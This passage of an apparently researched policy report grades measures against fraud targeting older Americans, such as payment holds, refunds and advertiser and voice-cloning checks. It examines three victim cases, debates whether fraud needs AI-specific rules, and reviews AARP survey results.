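| Technical support, $1.04 billion | Pop-ups, fake emails, calls | Gift cards most often; also cryptocurrency, transfers, couriers | Holds, kiosk limits, freezes after a report, duties on payment processors | Holds: A (indirect). Freezes, kiosk limits: C. Duties on processors: D |
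| Romance, most of $584 million | Social media, dating profiles | Gift cards most often; also cryptocurrency, transfers | Holds, monitoring of whole conversations, police restrictions on accounts | Holds: A (indirect). Monitoring, restrictions: D |
| Business email compromise, $568 million | Emails posing as a business contact | Bank transfers | Freezes, checks on the recipient's name, calling the contact back | Freezes: C. Name checks, calling back: D |
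| Government impersonation, $413 million | Calls, texts, spoofed emails | Gift cards most often; also cryptocurrency, couriers | Holds, blocking of spoofed numbers, sender registries, kiosk limits, warnings during calls | Holds: A (indirect). Blocking, registries, kiosk limits: C. Call warnings: D |
| Bank impersonation, part of the FTC's $422 million for business impostors | Calls, texts | Bank transfers, bitcoin ATMs | Refunds, call confirmation in the bank's app, sender registries | Refunds: B (indirect). Call confirmation, registries: C |
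| Family emergencies, over $5 million for all ages | Calls | Gift cards most often; also cash | Consent checks for voice cloning, blocking of spoofed numbers, calling back, code words | Blocking: C. The rest: D |

Some of these grades are debatable. Refunds get a B because Frontier Economics could compare British firms that the rule affected to different degrees, although it had no true control group. AARP created the BankSafe course for bank staff and helped evaluate it, so a C seems fairer than an A, even though the study had a comparison group. Two trials of lessons for older people, one in China, would earn an A for their design, but they measured knowledge and awareness rather than losses.

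The A grade for holds needs the most caution. Carlin and colleagues found that reports of abuse and recorded financial crimes against older people fell after states passed hold laws. The 2020 draft also found a 4.5% drop in personal bankruptcies, which is useful evidence because bankruptcies, unlike reports of abuse, don't depend on a bank employee deciding to file a report. A 2022 draft suggests that the effect grew from 0.3 fewer cases per county per month in the second year to 0.6 in the fourth.

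But the laws may work partly by deterring relatives. According to Bole, who summarised the published study, financial staff told family members and others about the new laws, which added to the deterrent effect. This could well discourage a nephew with access to his aunt's account, but a scammer in Cambodia will not hear about the laws and would have little to fear from them if he did. A hold could still stop a payment to him, though no study has measured how often that happens.

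Advertiser and licence checks target investment scams more directly, but the evidence for them comes from Taiwan's government and Meta, and it is based on the number of advertisements rather than the money lost. The best trial specifically on investment fraud tested short lessons, but its participants judged offers in a survey and had no savings at risk. The evidence on how to stop the scams that cost older people most is therefore among the weakest.

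Technical support scams are harder for phone companies to stop because the victim often makes the call, after seeing a pop-up or a fake email. In November 2024 the FTC extended its telemarketing rule to calls that people make to sellers of technical support. In 2025 it settled a case against Paddle, a payment processor it accused of helping such schemes collect money. Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and stop processing payments for technical support telemarketers. Without a processor, a scheme can't easily take card payments, but it can still ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency. The FTC has published nothing on whether losses fell as a result.

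Some figures are available for quick freezes. According to Almazora, the FTC referred 680 reports of large losses to the FBI in 2025, and the FBI's recovery team was able to act on 200 of them. Those 200 covered $18.7 million, of which banks froze more than $10.8 million, about 58%. A freeze is clearly worth attempting, but the team could not act on most of the referrals, and $10.8 million is well under 1% of what older people reported losing that year.

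### What would have missed each victim

Most of these measures, including advertiser checks, kiosk limits and British-style refunds, would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, who gave cash to a courier after a call in what sounded like her daughter's voice. A consent check could have helped only if the voice was a clone made with a product that ran an effective check. Blocking spoofed numbers would have helped only if the scammer used one. If Brightwell withdrew the cash for the courier, a bank teller might have delayed her. Otherwise, her best protection was to call her daughter.

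There were more chances to prevent Steve Beauchamp's loss. If the fake Elon Musk video was a paid advertisement, an advertiser check or facial recognition might have stopped it before he saw it. Phone rules, code words and call confirmation would have made no difference. He lost his money within several weeks, so a hold on the first large payment, which can last up to 25 days under the state model law, could have covered much of the scam. But the hold would have worked only if someone at his bank or broker had suspected fraud and Beauchamp had changed his mind before it ended.

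A scammer posing as a soap opera actor reached Abigail Ruvalcaba online. Advertiser verification would not have caught him because he did not need an advertisement, and phone rules would not have covered messages sent over the internet. A label on his videos might have raised doubts, unless it had been lost or he had removed it. Her bank could have questioned her transfers, including transfers of money from the sale of her home, but it could not have prevented the sale itself, on which she also lost money.

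A payment hold is the only measure that might have helped all three. In each case, it depended on an employee or a computer flagging something odd. For Ruvalcaba, it would also have had to overcome months of affection.

### Whether fraud needs rules specific to AI

Some rules apply only when AI is involved, such as consent checks for voice cloning, marks on AI-generated videos and extra penalties for fraudsters who use AI. Others, such as Britain's refund rule, apply whether or not the fraudster used AI.

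Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that AI now lets one scammer write to far more people at very little cost. Cloned voices also fool many listeners. If banks and platforms face many more scams, and more convincing ones, stopping them one at a time may not be enough, and it would make sense to limit the AI tools as well.

The opposing argument is that a bank can question a $40,000 transfer to a stranger, and a platform can check an advertiser's licence, whether or not the scammer used AI. Rules that apply only when a scammer uses AI can also be harder to enforce, because AI use is difficult to prove and scammers can switch tools.

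These positions lead to different predictions:

| Question | If fraud needs AI-specific rules | If general rules are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which losses grow fastest? | Losses to scams in which AI saves the most work | Losses to scams with weak controls on advertising and payments, with or without AI |
| How well do holds work? | Less well when the scammer used AI, because the victim is more convinced | About equally well |
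| What happens when AI companies tighten their safeguards? | Losses fall | Scammers switch tools and losses hardly change |

The timing of past losses favours the general approach a little. According to Rijo, the losses older people reported to the FTC rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so generative AI can't explain much of that growth. Losses then rose to $3.0 billion by 2025, which was slower growth in percentage terms but a larger increase in dollars. The annual totals can't rule out the possibility that AI kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

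Growth by type of scam also does not show whether AI is driving the increase in losses. Older people's losses to investment scams nearly doubled in 2025. This is what we would expect if AI were the cause, because investment scams have the largest share of losses from complaints that mention AI. But older people's losses to government impersonation also nearly doubled, and complaints that mention AI account for less than 1% of losses of that type. Either AI was not the main cause of that increase, or victims did not notice it, which is plausible if the scam was a fluent text message.

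In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, however, an AI partner persuaded more volunteers to install an app than a human partner did. If AI were also better at getting victims to ignore their banks, holds would become less effective. A scammer could presumably use a language model to suggest answers to the bank's questions while the victim stood at the counter. But such a small experiment is weak evidence of what retired people will do with their savings.

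Banks could test the prediction about holds with records they mostly already have. For each held payment that turns out to be a scam, they would record whether the customer cancelled it, insisted on it, or later sent the money another way. Investigators would then check a random sample of the scams for AI, using saved messages, recordings and seized computers rather than what victims noticed. Suppose customers cancelled 60% of held payments in scams without AI. A rate of about 60% in scams with AI would make the general argument look strong, while a rate of only 35% would give banks good reason to want limits on the tools. The investigators would have to compare scams of the same type and size, because AI is more common in investment scams, whose victims may be harder to persuade anyway.

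Safeguards in voice-cloning products are harder to test because researchers would need recordings of scam calls, which few victims have. Researchers could get more recordings by asking call-screening companies and volunteers to save suspicious calls where the law allows it. If voice-cloning companies then introduced proper consent checks at different times, researchers could see whether clones made with each company's product became less common in reported scams, and whether clones from other products replaced them.

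Participants in the dispute also conflate two kinds of AI-specific rule. A longer sentence or larger fine for using AI applies only after a prosecutor proves that a particular scammer used it, whereas a duty to check consent applies before any fraud takes place and requires no proof about a particular call. The difficulty of proving AI use is therefore a strong objection to the AI fraud bills but a weak one to consent checks. The main problem with consent checks is that scammers can use other tools.

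Even when a rule is general, the people who carry it out may have to keep up with AI. Criminals already use AI to forge identity documents, so an advertiser check that worked in 2023 may let more scammers through now. A platform can respond by checking licences against the regulator's own register, which a forged passport does not alter.

### What older Americans support

Public support is a separate matter from whether a measure works. In March 2026 AARP surveyed 1,032 Americans aged 50 and over, a wider group than the people aged 60 and over in federal fraud statistics. It asked how important various measures were:

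| Measure | Share calling it important |
|---|---|
| Requiring social media companies to find and remove scam advertisements | 98% |
| Requiring phone companies to use better technology to block scam calls and texts | 98% |
| Working with foreign police against organised scam groups | 97% |
| Requiring banks and payment apps to stop suspicious transactions and warn customers | 97% |
| Requiring stronger protections for gift cards | 93% |
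| Creating a government fund to return recovered money to victims | 82% |

According to AARP's summary of a separate survey it ran in February 2026, 92% of people aged 50 and over considered laws against fraud at cryptocurrency kiosks important. Nine in ten supported more federal money for state and local police to investigate scams, and more than eight in ten wanted victims to be able to deduct stolen money from their taxable income.

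These results are strong evidence that older Americans don't see fraud as purely their own responsibility, but they are much less useful for choosing between measures. The difference between 97% and 98% is well within the margin of error for a survey of this size, and almost anyone will call a measure against fraud important if the question mentions no drawbacks. AARP also campaigns for several of these policies, including stronger legal authority for banks to delay suspicious transactions. The table leaves out refunds from banks and safeguards in AI products, two of the most disputed proposals.

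AARP also concludes that older Americans underestimate how much fraud costs its victims, because only 16% put the average loss for an older person above $50,000, while the FBI's average for 2024 was $83,000. The FBI's average for 2025 is only $38,500, even though total losses rose, because it divides losses by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. The same calculation gives about $33,000 for 2024, so the $83,000 average presumably includes only people who reported a loss. By AARP's comparison, a guess of $35,000 is an underestimate, though it is close to the 2024 average across all complaints.

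A better survey would also ask respondents about the drawbacks of these measures, for example whether they would accept a two-week delay on their own large transfers or higher bank charges to pay for other customers' refunds.
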